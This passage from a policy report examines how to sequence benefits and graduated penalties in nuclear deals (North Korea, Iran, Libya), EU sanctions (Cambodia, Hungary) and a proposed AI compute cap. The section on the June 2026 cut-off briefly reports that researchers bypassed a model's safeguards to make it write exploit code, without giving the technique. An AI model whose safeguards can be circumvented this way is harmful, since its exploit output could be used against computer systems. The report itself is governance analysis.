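Leon Sigal gives a different account in 38 North's *Bad History* (2017). He argues that Washington did little to improve relations, was slow to start the reactors and seldom delivered oil on time. He writes that North Korea started acquiring enrichment technology only after it warned in 1997 that it need not keep the agreement if the United States didn't. He also thinks Washington ignored a North Korean offer in October 2002 to give up enrichment. Condoleezza Rice, then the national security adviser, later wrote that there "might have been an opening". The late deliveries and the secret programme both happened, but nobody outside North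 Korea can be sure that one caused the other. If North Korea's dealings with Pakistan began before 1997, as some accounts say, the delays can't fully explain them.

The freeze still stopped plutonium production at Yongbyon for eight years. According to Sigal, North Korea's other facilities decayed beyond salvage, so part of the reversible freeze became permanent. But the spent fuel stayed in the country, and after oil deliveries stopped, North Korea extracted enough plutonium from it for five or six bombs.

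### The Six-Party Talks, 2003 to 2009

The next negotiations also included China, Japan, Russia and South Korea. In a joint statement on 19 September 2005, North Korea promised to abandon its nuclear weapons, and the six governments agreed to proceed by "action for action". But the US Treasury had just taken steps against a bank in Macau that held about $25 million of North Korean money. North Korea boycotted the talks, and in October 2006 it tested its first nuclear device.

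In February 2007 the parties divided the work into phases. In the first phase, North Korea would shut down Yongbyon in return for 50,000 tons of oil. The shutdown was supposed to take 60 days but took five months, largely because banks were afraid to transfer the money from Macau even after Washington had agreed to its release. A provider that promises to lift sanctions can't make private companies act as if the sanctions were gone.

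In the second phase, North Korea would disable Yongbyon in 11 steps and declare its nuclear programmes. The other five would each supply the equivalent of 200,000 tons of oil, including the first shipment. The United States would remove North Korea from its list of state sponsors of terrorism. Permanent dismantlement would follow in a third phase.

Each side adjusted its pace to the other's. In June 2008 North Korea complained that it had done 80 per cent of the disabling but received 36 per cent of the energy aid, according to Manyin and Nikitin (2009), in *Foreign Assistance to North Korea*. That autumn it slowed its removal of fuel rods from the reactor from 30 a day to 15, as Arms Control Today's *North Korea Hedges on Nuclear Sampling* reported. About 3,000 of the 8,000 rods remained, so this limited and easily reversible step added roughly 100 days to the work.

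Verification was harder to divide. On 26 June 2008 North Korea handed over its declaration, reportedly listing 38 kilograms of plutonium. The United States wanted a way to check that figure before taking North Korea off the terrorism list, but the agreement on the second phase didn't require one. Rice, by then secretary of state, acknowledged that the United States had brought verification forward from the third phase. North Korea stopped the disabling work and began to reverse it.

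The two governments reached an understanding in October, and the United States took North Korea off the list. American officials said North Korea had agreed orally to let inspectors take samples, which could reveal how much plutonium it had made. North Korea said it was bound only by the written terms, which didn't mention sampling. The last round of talks failed over this point in December, as Arms Control Today reported in *Six-Party Talks Stall Over Sampling*.

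By then the United States had almost no leverage left in the exchange. It had supplied all its oil, and Russia and China refused to stop theirs. Japan had sent nothing because of a separate dispute over North Korea's abduction of Japanese citizens. By March 2009 North Korea had received the equivalent of 690,000 of the promised million tons of oil. It launched a rocket in April, expelled the inspectors after the Security Council condemned the launch, and tested another nuclear device in May.

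Sigal blames Washington for demanding verification early and holding up aid. Kim, in *The Torturous Dilemma*, describes mistakes on both sides. North Korea began reversing the disablement of its nuclear facilities when the United States delayed the delisting, but it later denied making an agreement that had helped it get delisted. The United States had good reason to want samples to check North Korea's declaration, but it would have done better to insist on them before signing the second-phase agreement.

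### Iran, 2013 to 2026

In their interim deal of November 2013, Iran, the United States and five other powers exchanged modest steps. Over six months, Iran stopped enriching uranium above 5 per cent and diluted or converted its stock of 20 per cent uranium, which was closer to weapons grade. In return, it received $4.2 billion of its frozen oil money in eight instalments, two of which depended on progress with the dilution. The powers also suspended some trade sanctions but kept the main ones on oil and banking. Either side could have gone back to its old position within months.

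The full agreement of July 2015 required Iran to do much more before it received the main relief. Iran removed about two thirds of its 19,000 installed centrifuges, shipped some 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia and filled the core of the Arak reactor with concrete. The IAEA confirmed these steps on 16 January 2016, and the main nuclear sanctions ended the same day. Relief could begin at once because John Kerry, the American secretary of state, had issued the US waivers three months earlier, to take effect when Iran had carried out the steps.

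This order protected the provider at the start but left Iran more exposed afterwards. A president acting alone could restore American sanctions, and President Trump did so after leaving the deal on 8 May 2018. The sanctions returned in two batches, in August and November. Iran couldn't retrieve its uranium or quickly repair the Arak reactor, although its spare centrifuges were in storage at Natanz.

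Iran kept to the limits for another year while European governments tried to preserve some of its trade. Iran then expanded its nuclear programme in stages.

| Date | Iran's action |
|---|---|
| May 2019 | Announces that it will stop observing the limits on its stocks |
| July 2019 | Exceeds 300 kilograms of enriched uranium and the 3.67 per cent enrichment limit |
| September 2019 | Drops limits on centrifuge research |
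| November 2019 | Resumes enrichment at its underground plant at Fordow |
| January 2020 | Drops the limit on the number of centrifuges |
| January 2021 | Enriches to 20 per cent |
| April 2021 | Enriches to 60 per cent |

Iran made its first five announcements about 60 days apart and said it would reverse the steps if it got its sanctions relief back. This resembles action for action in reverse. But it didn't bring back American relief, and Iran's engineers gained knowledge of advanced centrifuges that no later deal could remove. The last two increases also followed the killing of an Iranian nuclear scientist and sabotage at Natanz, so sanctions weren't the only cause.

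Trump argued that the 2015 Iran nuclear deal was bad from the start, because its main limits would expire and it didn't cover missiles or Iran's allies in the region. Iran replied that it had kept its word, and that the text let it stop complying if sanctions returned. The record up to 2018 mostly supports Iran, since the IAEA repeatedly found it within the limits, apart from two small excesses of heavy water in 2016. Trump objected to what the deal left out, so a better ordering of benefits and restraint wouldn't have answered his complaints.

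By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. That month Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites, and in September European governments restored UN sanctions through the deal's snapback procedure. American and Israeli strikes on 28 February 2026 started a wider war. After a ceasefire in April, the United States and Iran agreed a memorandum in June. Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium, and the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them, according to AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026). Today.Az's *US-Iran interim accord links nuclear curbs to economic revival* (2026) adds that the dilution would take place in Iran under IAEA supervision, and that the two sides gave themselves 60 days to agree on the rest.

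The memorandum collapsed in July as the two sides disagreed over the Strait of Hormuz, which carries much of the world's oil. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, complained that fighting had resumed 15 days after the deal, according to Hindustan Times' *US-Iran nuclear talks hit deadlock over enriched uranium stockpile, military escalation feared*.

Since then the argument has been largely about who goes first. In September Iran proposed a seven-day plan in which the United States would carry out its commitments before Iran opened the strait. Fakti's *Iran keeps plan to reopen the Strait of Hormuz on the table* reports that mediators shortened this to two days, and that Araghchi said it could even take two hours. The United States would still have had to act first, and Araghchi says it refused. JNS's *Iran’s top diplomat sets ‘red lines’ on uranium stockpile* quotes him as calling the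 plan dead, while Fakti reports him saying that it is still available. A naval blockade and a closed strait are both easy to resume, so going first would carry fairly little risk for either side. The dispute is probably as much about pride and what comes afterward as about the risk of being cheated.

Inspections are stuck in a similar way. Iran declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan to the IAEA in 2025 but has never let inspectors see it, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). In November the agency asked for "incremental steps" towards access. An Iranian deputy foreign minister answered that inspectors could visit the damaged sites only after the war had permanently ended and Iran's other conditions had been met, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*. On 1 December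 the talks were still deadlocked.

### Libya, 2003 to 2011

In December 2003 Muammar Gaddafi announced that Libya would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. Within weeks an American aircraft flew out about 25 tonnes of nuclear and missile equipment and documents. The main rewards came later. The United States ended most of its trade sanctions during 2004, but it did not restore full diplomatic relations or remove Libya from its terrorism list until 2006.

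Libya had been more careful when it settled with the families of the 270 people killed in the 1988 Lockerbie bombing. It promised up to $10 million for each victim, but tied $4 million to the end of UN sanctions, $4 million to the end of American sanctions and $2 million to its removal from the American list of state sponsors of terrorism. In November 2009 it also used the last of its nuclear material as leverage. It held up a shipment of spent fuel containing about five kilograms of highly enriched uranium, while Gaddafi's son complained to American diplomats that the promised rewards were coming too slowly. The fuel left a month later.

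In 2011 NATO aircraft intervened in an uprising against Gaddafi, and rebels killed him that October. North Korea's foreign ministry had already called the 2003 bargain a trick to disarm Libya before attacking it. When John Bolton, Trump's national security adviser, proposed Libya as a model for North Korea in 2018, North Korea threatened to cancel a summit.

Western governments replied that they had intervened to protect civilians and had never promised to defend Gaddafi against his own people. That is true, but it would hardly reassure another ruler in his position. It is also unclear whether keeping the programme would have saved him, since much of the equipment was still in crates and Libya was probably years from a bomb. The case suggests that a state that gives up a capability first has nothing to bargain with later. It is weaker evidence that Western governments planned to betray Libya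 from the start.

### What each side could take back

| Step | How easily the side that took it can undo it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lifting sanctions | Within months, by one government's decision | The United States restored them three to six months after leaving the Iran deal |
| Delivering fuel | Cannot recover it, but can stop the next shipment | KEDO stopped the oil within weeks |
| Building a reactor | Easily before completion, with great difficulty afterwards | KEDO abandoned two unfinished reactors |
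| Freezing equipment | Within weeks or months | Yongbyon's reactor ran again about two months after the inspectors left |
| Disabling equipment | Within about a year, by design | North Korea resumed extracting plutonium in 2009, but the reactor stayed shut until 2013 |
| Storing equipment at home | Within months | Iran reinstalled centrifuges |
| Destroying equipment or sending it abroad | Over years, if at all | Arak's reactor had still not operated by 2025 |
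| Revealing sites and records | Never | Iran's declared sites became targets |

A fair sequence would pair steps that are about equally hard to reverse, such as a freeze and a temporary waiver. The 2013 Iran deal roughly did this. In the 2015 deal, Iran took some nearly permanent steps in return for sanctions relief that one signature could end, and Libya's bargain was even more lopsided.

### A sequence for AI

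Suppose a country with several chip clusters large enough to need monitoring agrees to a cap like the one Scher and colleagues propose. It could pause large training runs on the first day, because it would lose little by pausing and could easily resume, though nobody could verify the pause yet. The remaining steps might go as follows.

| Time | Recipient | Provider | Most exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
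| Months 1–3 | Declares all its large clusters | Declares its own clusters and opens narrow hosted tools, such as one that reads medical scans | Recipient, which can't take back the list |
| Months 4–12 | Admits inspectors to a few sites, then to all of them | Opens a general model to hospitals, then to ministries | Recipient, if inspectors leak what they see |
| Year 2 | Accepts a permanent, monitored cap on training | Opens its newest hosted model to the whole country | Provider, if there is a hidden cluster |
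| Year 3 onwards | Moves surplus chips to a site under joint control | Adds rented computing power for approved uses and renews everything yearly | Recipient, which can no longer resume training quickly |

The recipient could reduce its early exposure by handing over the declaration in encrypted form, with a separate key for each site, and releasing the keys one at a time as the benefits arrived. The provider couldn't read the unopened entries, and the recipient couldn't change them undetected. Sébastien Philippe and colleagues proposed such a method for nuclear declarations in 2019. The method would not reveal a cluster that the recipient had left out of the declaration, so the provider would still need its own intelligence.

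The agreement should also specify, before the first declaration, which records and chips inspectors may examine. Leaving this until later would invite the kind of dispute over inspection that ended the Six-Party Talks. Hosted access would at least avoid the other difficulty the Americans had in 2008, because a provider supplies it continuously. The provider should avoid promising a large national data centre as the final reward, since that would be as hard to deliver in stages as KEDO's reactors were.

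Building up access slowly need not weaken deterrence much. In the earlier example, full access worth 10 a year deters a breakout that would gain the recipient up to about 457. If access is worth 2 in the first year, 5 in the second and 10 from then on, the limit at the start is still about 437, because most of what the recipient would lose lies in later years. If the recipient suspects that the provider will stop at 5, the limit is only about 251. Deterrence in the early stages therefore depends heavily on whether the recipient believes that the later increases will happen.

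The sequence can't be too slow either, because a forbidden training run needs fewer chips each year. A hidden cluster too small to matter in the first month could be dangerous by the time the cap took effect. This is a reason to put inspections before generous access and, as the stages proceed, to lower the size above which states must declare a cluster.

In the third year the recipient faces the problem Iran had in 2016, because it would give up equipment in return for access that the provider could end in minutes. It might prefer to keep the surplus chips at home under seal, as Iran kept its centrifuges. It could then restart within weeks if the provider broke its promise, but a state planning a breakout could restart just as quickly.

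## How could benefits be withdrawn in steps?

A provider that builds up benefits in stages can also withdraw them in stages. It might end a recipient's access to rented computing power if the recipient refuses an inspection, and withdraw all benefits only if the recipient carries out a forbidden training run. The European Union has used partial penalties against Cambodia since 2020 and against Hungary from 2022 to 2026, with very different results.

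### Why a single total cut-off is a poor threat

A provider whose only penalty is a total cut-off will hesitate to use it for small violations. It would probably overlook a chip report that arrived a month late, and the recipient would learn that deadlines don't matter. The Pressler amendment had this defect, because it gave presidents no penalty short of ending Pakistan's aid.

A total cut-off also leaves the recipient with no benefit left to lose. In the earlier example, the threat of losing the benefit deters breakouts with gains of up to about 457. Once the provider has cut the recipient off for good, only the cost of the attempt deters it, and the limit falls to about 46. Permanently cutting off a recipient over a late report would therefore make a breakout more likely.

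### What small penalties can do

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had shared pastures, forests and irrigation water for generations without ruining them. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she found that these communities usually started with small penalties and raised them for more serious or repeated offences. In some Japanese villages, a guard who caught someone gathering plants out of season might demand only cash or sake. A serious offender could lose tools and a horse until he paid a fine, and the village could eventually ostracise him. In 2010, Michael Cox and colleagues reviewed 91 later studies and found broad support for Ostrom's principles for managing shared resources, which include graduated penalties.

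Ostrom argues that people often break rules because of a bad year or a misunderstanding. A small fine is enough to show them that the guards are watching. It also reassures their neighbours, who are willing to follow the rules as long as others do. A heavy fine for a first offence could lead someone who had made a mistake to oppose the whole arrangement.

This reasoning suits late reports and muddled paperwork much better than it suits a forbidden training run. A pasture recovers from one extra cow, but a state that has trained a dangerous model can keep it. Villagers also catch most offences early because they see each other every day.

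Small penalties can encourage offences. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini (2000) studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, six of which introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late. Late collections at those six roughly doubled, and they stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. The parents seem to have treated the fine as the price of extra child care. A government might similarly decide that keeping inspectors out of one site was worth losing a quarter of its benefits.

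A violator can also use the steps to gain time. Each step usually comes with a warning, a deadline and a chance to reply, and the state can continue its forbidden work throughout.

### Cambodia's trade preferences

The EU's Everything But Arms scheme lets the least developed countries export anything except weapons to the EU without duties or quotas. The EU can withdraw this access from a country that seriously and systematically violates the principles of certain human rights and labour conventions.

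Cambodia's government arrested the main opposition leader, Kem Sokha, in September 2017. Two months later the Supreme Court dissolved his party and banned 118 of its officials from politics for five years. The ruling party then won all 125 seats in the 2018 election, according to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 12.2.2020 amending Annexes II and IV* (2020).

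The Commission opened a withdrawal procedure in February 2019, monitored Cambodia for six months and sent it a report in November. On 12 February 2020 it decided to withdraw some of Cambodia's trade preferences, and the cut took effect on 12 August, 18 months after the procedure began. The cut covered about a fifth of Cambodia's yearly exports to the EU, or €1 billion, according to WorldECR's *Commission ‘partially withdraws’ Cambodia’s preferential access to the EU market*. These goods could still enter the EU, but importers had to pay the standard duty. The duty on most clothing is 12 per cent, so if sales had stayed the same, importers would have paid roughly €120 million a year.

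Cambodia lost its preferences for some clothes and shoes and for all travel goods and sugar. New industries, high-value clothing and some other shoes kept theirs, according to EUbusiness. The European Commission said it had considered the effect on workers, Cambodia's need to diversify its exports, and the progress the country had made during the procedure.

Cambodia made that progress while the larger penalty was still only a threat, but the progress was selective. The government settled many court cases against trade unionists and resolved some land disputes in the sugar industry. It also released Kem Sokha from judicial supervision two days before the Commission sent its report, but kept him out of politics. The Commission found no significant progress on political rights. These results make sense if the government was willing to give up only what didn't threaten its hold on power.

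The Cambodia Daily's *Government pledges to remain firm after EBA decision* reported that Cambodia's foreign ministry responded to the decision by rejecting the use of trade as a pretext for interference. In March 2023, a court sentenced Kem Sokha to 27 years of house arrest for treason.

The cut seems to have had a lasting but bearable cost for Cambodia. The European Commission's *Joint Report to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) puts EU imports from Cambodia under the scheme at €4.17 billion in 2019 and €4.21 billion in 2024. Imports from Bangladesh, which kept all its preferences, grew by 24 per cent over the same period. If Cambodia's had grown as fast, they would have been almost €1 billion higher in 2024. The comparison is rough because the two countries differ in other ways and the figures leave out goods on which importers paid duty.

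Cambodia could get its preferences back by restoring the opposition's political rights and revising its laws on parties and non-governmental organisations, EUbusiness reported in 2020. The Commission's July 2026 report mentions the withdrawal but no reinstatement. The EU's latest monitoring mission to Cambodia was in June 2019, according to GSP Hub.

A further cut doesn't look likely either. When Cambodia's prime minister visited Brussels in February 2026, EU officials raised human rights again, according to The Brussels Times' *Cambodia edges closer to EU ties amid rights concerns and border peace*. But they also discussed support for Cambodia when it stops being classed as a least developed country in 2029. The EU's ambassador has said that the current preferences will continue for three years after that, according to Kiripost's *EU Welcomes Cambodia’s Planned Exit from LDC Status in 2029*.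 Cambodia has in effect accepted the cost of the first cut and stayed at that level.

### Hungary's EU funds

In December 2022 the Council, which represents the EU's member governments, suspended €6.3 billion of regional development funds for Hungary. It cited weak action against corruption, conflicts of interest and irregularities in public contracts, according to Calea Europeană's *Comisia Europeană propune deblocarea a 4,2 miliarde de euro*. The Commission had proposed suspending €7.5 billion, but the Council chose a smaller sum because Hungary had carried out some of the reforms the EU wanted.

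The suspension cost Hungary more over time, because the EU cancels funds that go unused for too long. Hungary permanently lost about €1 billion at the end of 2024. A similar loss a year later would explain why only €4.2 billion was left to release in 2026.

Prime Minister Viktor Orbán's government did make some concessions. It set up an Integrity Authority to watch over EU money and in 2023 gave judges more independence. That December, a day before a summit at which Orbán could have blocked the start of Ukraine's membership talks, the Commission released about €10 billion that it had withheld under other rules. The Commission said Hungary had met the conditions on judges, but the European Parliament challenged the decision in court. Other governments could easily have concluded that the power to veto would help them recover funds as much as reform would.

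The main reforms came only after Orbán lost the election of April 2026. His successor, Péter Magyar, had campaigned on a promise to recover the money. He reached a deal with the Commission on 29 May, within weeks of taking office (Pala, 2026, *EU unlocks billions in funds for Hungary after reform progress*). To get the full amount, Hungary had to meet 27 "super-milestones" and more than 100 other targets, according to Antena 3's *Comisia Europeană deblochează 4,2 miliarde de euro pentru Ungaria*.

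Hungary agreed to join the European Public Prosecutor's Office, gave the Integrity Authority more power, required officials to declare their wealth and let courts review more decisions by prosecutors. It notified the Commission of its corrective measures on 9 September. The Commission then proposed ending the suspension, and the Council agreed, according to Mediafax's *Consiliul UE a încheiat mecanismul de condiționalitate impus Ungariei*.

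Hungary didn't receive the €4.2 billion at once. It has to submit payment requests, which the Commission checks separately, according to Origo's *Itt a bejelentés, az Európai Bizottság felszabadítaná a befagyasztott milliárdokat* (2026). When the Council decided, the Commission was still assessing whether Hungary had met the conditions for another €10 billion from the EU's pandemic recovery fund. About €2 billion more was blocked over asylum, academic freedom and a child-protection law that critics said discriminated against gay and transgender people. Hungary's parliament has since replaced that law, according to Refresher's *EÚ ukončila konanie voči Maďarsku*.

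The suspension therefore failed to get the main reforms from the government it targeted, but gave the next one a strong reason to act quickly. It may also have helped Magyar win, although voters had other reasons to want a change after 16 years. Cambodians couldn't vote their government out in the same way, because it had banned the main opposition party. An AI provider couldn't count on a change of government anyway, since a state could finish a forbidden training run long before the next election.

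### What AI proposals offer

AI proposals describe how to escalate force in more detail than how to withdraw benefits in steps. Scher and colleagues mention visa bans as a form of pressure, and the penalties in their draft can escalate to military strikes. Sabotage under MAIM can also escalate to military strikes. Belfield's import ban is close to a single large step.

Finke distinguishes two kinds of enforcement in the existing literature. The first is sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council, as with other treaties, and the second is mutual kill switches. A single switch for a whole data centre can only shut all of it down, but with a separate switch for each group of chips, members could shut down a tenth of the data centre and leave the rest running.

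### An illustrative ladder for AI

Suppose a quarter of the benefit is rented computing power, a quarter is companies' access to a general model, and the rest is model access for the government and public services. The provider withdraws computing power first because it is the part most useful for a breakout.

| Breach | Evidence needed | Benefit withdrawn | Time limit | Conditions for return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
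| The state files a report on its chips over 30 days late | The missed deadline | New model releases, after a warning | Until the report arrives; after 90 days it counts as a refused inspection | A complete report |
| It keeps inspectors out of a site for over seven days | The inspectors' dated record | A quarter: rented computing power | Four years; after 60 days without entry it counts as an undeclared cluster | Entry to the site and an account of any missing chips |
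| It has an undeclared cluster above the permitted size | A count of the chips, or two independent sources, such as power use and sales records | Half: computing power and the companies' model | Eight years | A full declaration, and the chips moved to a monitored site |
| It carries out a training run above the cap | Chip logs, the model itself, or an insider's account that technical evidence supports | Everything except protected services | None | A new agreement, after it gives up the model and the chips |

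The next table applies the compliance example to these penalties. It assumes that the benefit is worth 10 a year more than the alternative, the discount factor is 0.9 and the penalty starts after one year. Losing a quarter of the benefit, or 2.5 a year, for four years therefore means a loss of 2.5 × (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.656), or about 7.7 after discounting. The last column shows the most a state could gain from a breakout and still be deterred by the threat of losing the remaining benefit.

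| Penalty | Cost if discovery is certain | Expected cost at a 50 per cent chance of discovery | Breakout gain still deterred |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter for four years | 7.7 | 3.9 | 422 |
| Half for eight years | 25.6 | 12.8 | 340 |
| Everything for eight years | 51.3 | 25.6 | 223 |
| Everything for good | 90 | 45 | 46 |

After a partial penalty, the recipient still has a lot to lose, so most of the deterrent against breakout remains. Even a total suspension leaves a limit of 223 if the recipient believes it will end after eight years. This is the main argument for specifying how the recipient can regain the benefits.

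A 50 per cent chance of discovery halves every expected loss, but this matters more for breaches a state can hide, such as a secret cluster, than for those it can't, such as refusing an inspection. If a state values a hidden cluster at 20, a certain loss of 25.6 would deter it but an expected loss of 12.8 would not. The provider could raise the penalty for hidden breaches to make up for this, but better detection would help more, because at a 50 per cent chance of discovery even a total and permanent cut-off is an expected loss of only 45.

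Penalties should increase for repeated breaches, so that governments don't simply accept the lower penalties and keep breaking the agreement. For example, a state that refused an inspection for the second time in five years could face the penalty for having an undeclared cluster.

The conditions for restoring benefits involve a similar trade-off. If the suspension ended as soon as inspectors got into the site, a state could keep them out for a few weeks, clear the building and lose very little. If it always lasted four years, the state would have less reason to let them in. The provider could shorten the suspension to two years for a state that cooperates fully. Cooperation would then cut the state's loss from 7.7 to about 4.3, and the state would still lose something by refusing.

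It is much harder to set conditions for restoring benefits after a forbidden training run. A state can hand over chips for inspectors to count, but it can't prove that it has deleted every copy of a model. The provider would have to accept the risk that a copy remains or exclude the state permanently, which would remove the state's reason to behave better.

### When the provider should skip the steps

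Withdrawing benefits in steps works only if the steps take less time than a breakout. Under the deadlines above, a state could file its report 90 days late and then keep inspectors out for another 60, so it would have five months before it lost half the benefit.

Based on Scher and colleagues' figures for sixteen H100s, a state with 400 of these chips could use those five months to complete a training run about five times the size of their 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP cap. That would breach the agreement, but it is less than twice the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3, a model from 2024. With 100,000 chips, a state could complete a run 1,000 times the size of the cap in about four months. These estimates optimistically assume that large clusters work as efficiently as small ones.

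A state without enough chips at one site would also have to build somewhere to put them. Such construction has taken at least four months so far, and Finke reports that the fastest planned build of a gigawatt data centre is expected to take 12 months. A large construction site is hard to hide, so the provider might get some warning.

The provider should therefore compare the time left on the ladder with its estimate of how quickly the state could succeed. If the state could succeed first, the provider should immediately suspend everything except protected services and investigate afterwards. In the example, a complying recipient would lose only about 0.8 from a mistaken one-month suspension. The damage would be greater if the recipient began to expect such mistakes, so the suspension should lapse after a few weeks unless the provider produces evidence.

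The EU took 18 months to penalise Cambodia under its trade scheme, which would be far too long for an AI agreement. From January 2027, new rules for the scheme will introduce an urgent procedure for withdrawing preferences after particularly grave violations, according to the European Commission.

Suspending all benefits at once won't necessarily stop a breakout. A state that trains on its own chips can continue without the provider's services, so the suspension only adds to what it loses by breaking out. The provider would then have to rely on the other measures Scher and colleagues describe, including sabotage.

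### Which services to spare

Some services, such as those used to treat hospital patients, should continue even after a forbidden training run, because the patients had no part in the breach. Penalties can easily harm the wrong people. When the EU suspended Hungary's funds in a dispute over corruption, it also barred universities run by public-interest foundations from new grants under Erasmus+ and Horizon Europe, its student exchange and research programmes, which harmed students and researchers.

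The provider also has selfish reasons to keep providing some services. If it withheld security updates, criminals could break into the recipient's systems and use them against other countries. Inspectors would still need their monitoring tools, and both governments would need a working channel for reporting accidents.

Exemptions weaken the threat, though not by much if they are narrow. If protected services were worth 2 of the 10 a year, the recipient would lose 72 instead of 90 from a permanent cut-off of everything else, and the threat would deter breakouts with gains of up to about 375 instead of 457. If the exemptions covered half the benefit, the largest gain it could deter would fall to about 251.

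A general model is difficult to exempt from a cut-off, because engineers could use a hospital's account to write training code. The provider could keep supplying only narrow medical tools and give hospitals a few weeks to move their other work to an open model. The agreement should list the protected services, so that the provider doesn't have to define them during a dispute, as the IAEA had to with Iran's projects. A government facing a cut-off would have a strong incentive to describe its data centres as medical.

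## Who should decide that a benefit is withdrawn?

In June 2026, one American official's order cut off worldwide access to two frontier models in an evening. This is the closest so far to a real test of hosted access as a benefit that a provider can take back, although the order had nothing to do with a promise of AI restraint.

### The cut-off of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few organisations that defend computer systems, under its Project Glasswing programme.

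At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordering it not to let any foreign national use either model without a licence. The order took effect at once and covered foreigners inside the United States, as well as Anthropic's own foreign staff. Lutnick also threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, as it explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models kept working.

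Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department sends privately to tell a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. It has sent these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers, but never one this broad, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, which is an odd basis for an order that also covered Canadians.

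The department also had to treat using a model over the internet as an export. Companies had long relied on three of the department's own advisory opinions, issued between 2009 and 2014, to conclude that it was not. Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. An American customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

The stated reason was a report by researchers at Amazon, who had got round Fable 5's safeguards and made the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the concern, and officials described the evidence to the company only orally. Anthropic objected that a narrow flaw was no reason to recall a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people",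 and that the same standard would halt new releases across the industry.

Anthropic later reported that every model it tested could write the same exploit, including its own much weaker ones and Kimi K2.7, an open Chinese model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the administration thought the company had not taken Amazon's warning seriously. Other observers suspected a grudge. In February, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after a dispute over military contracts, according to Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026).

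On 26 June Lutnick let more than 100 American institutions use Mythos 5 again, but reserved the right to change the list "at any time". He lifted the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had added a filter that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also refuses harmless coding requests more often. It also promised the government early access to future models, and staff and computing power to test them. The Commerce Department may impose the licence requirement again if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments, according to the letter quoted in Alberto's *Fable is Back*.

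### A cut-off that no recipient could have prevented

No foreign ministry or hospital lost Fable 5 because of its own conduct, and none could have got the model back by behaving differently. The conditions in the letter of 30 June apply to Anthropic. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) describes an American concern that Mythos had gone to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. This was the closest thing to a condition on recipients, but it concerned a customer's connections rather than a broken promise of restraint.

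The case therefore showed that the government could revoke access, but not that access depended on the recipient's conduct. It did provide some evidence of resolve, because the government cut off Anthropic's newest products even though the company was worth more than $900 billion and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A recipient that had assumed Washington would never hurt its own companies should now take a threat of withdrawal more seriously.

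But a recipient that complies is as exposed to this kind of cut-off as one that cheats. Suppose the events of June raised a government's estimate of the yearly risk of an undeserved, permanent cut-off from 2 per cent to 10 per cent. In the earlier example, the largest gain from breakout that the threat deters would fall from about 387 to about 241. An 18-day interruption does little damage by itself, and most of the harm to deterrence comes from governments now seeing an undeserved cut-off as more likely.

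Allied governments made a similar complaint. At the G7 summit the following week, President Macron of France called the order a "strictly nationalist" reaction (Newsday, 2026), although he welcomed American recognition that such models could be dangerous. He also argued that nobody would buy American AI if they feared it could be shut off at any moment (Stargardter, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). The European Commission insisted that such measures must not discriminate against partners (Techzine, *EU investigates control directive of Anthropic AI models*). More than 100 senior American and allied cyber experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions (German Marshall Fund, *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*).

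### What allies have been promised since

G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give other countries, or selected companies in them, access to advanced American models. By early December 2026, no binding guarantee of such access was publicly known. Allies have instead gained and lost access case by case.

The EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September, after long negotiations, according to The New Indian Express's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). The model had been released three months earlier. Also in September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute until American agencies had tested them. Anthropic did not give the institute Mythos 5.1, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.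 By 11 October the administration had dropped the request, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). Britain's access changed twice within weeks, even though it is among the closest American allies and had tested such models for years.

The chip rule of November 2026 doesn't settle the matter either. It rescinded an unenforced Biden administration control on exporting model weights, but it gives nobody a right to use a hosted model. Holland & Knight report that it also added a licence requirement for advanced chips going to the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved buyers. In July an Emirati minister, Omran Sharaf, had asked that partners help design such controls "rather than having something that gets imposed", according to Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). The rule took effect on publication, and the department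 invited comments for the next 60 days.

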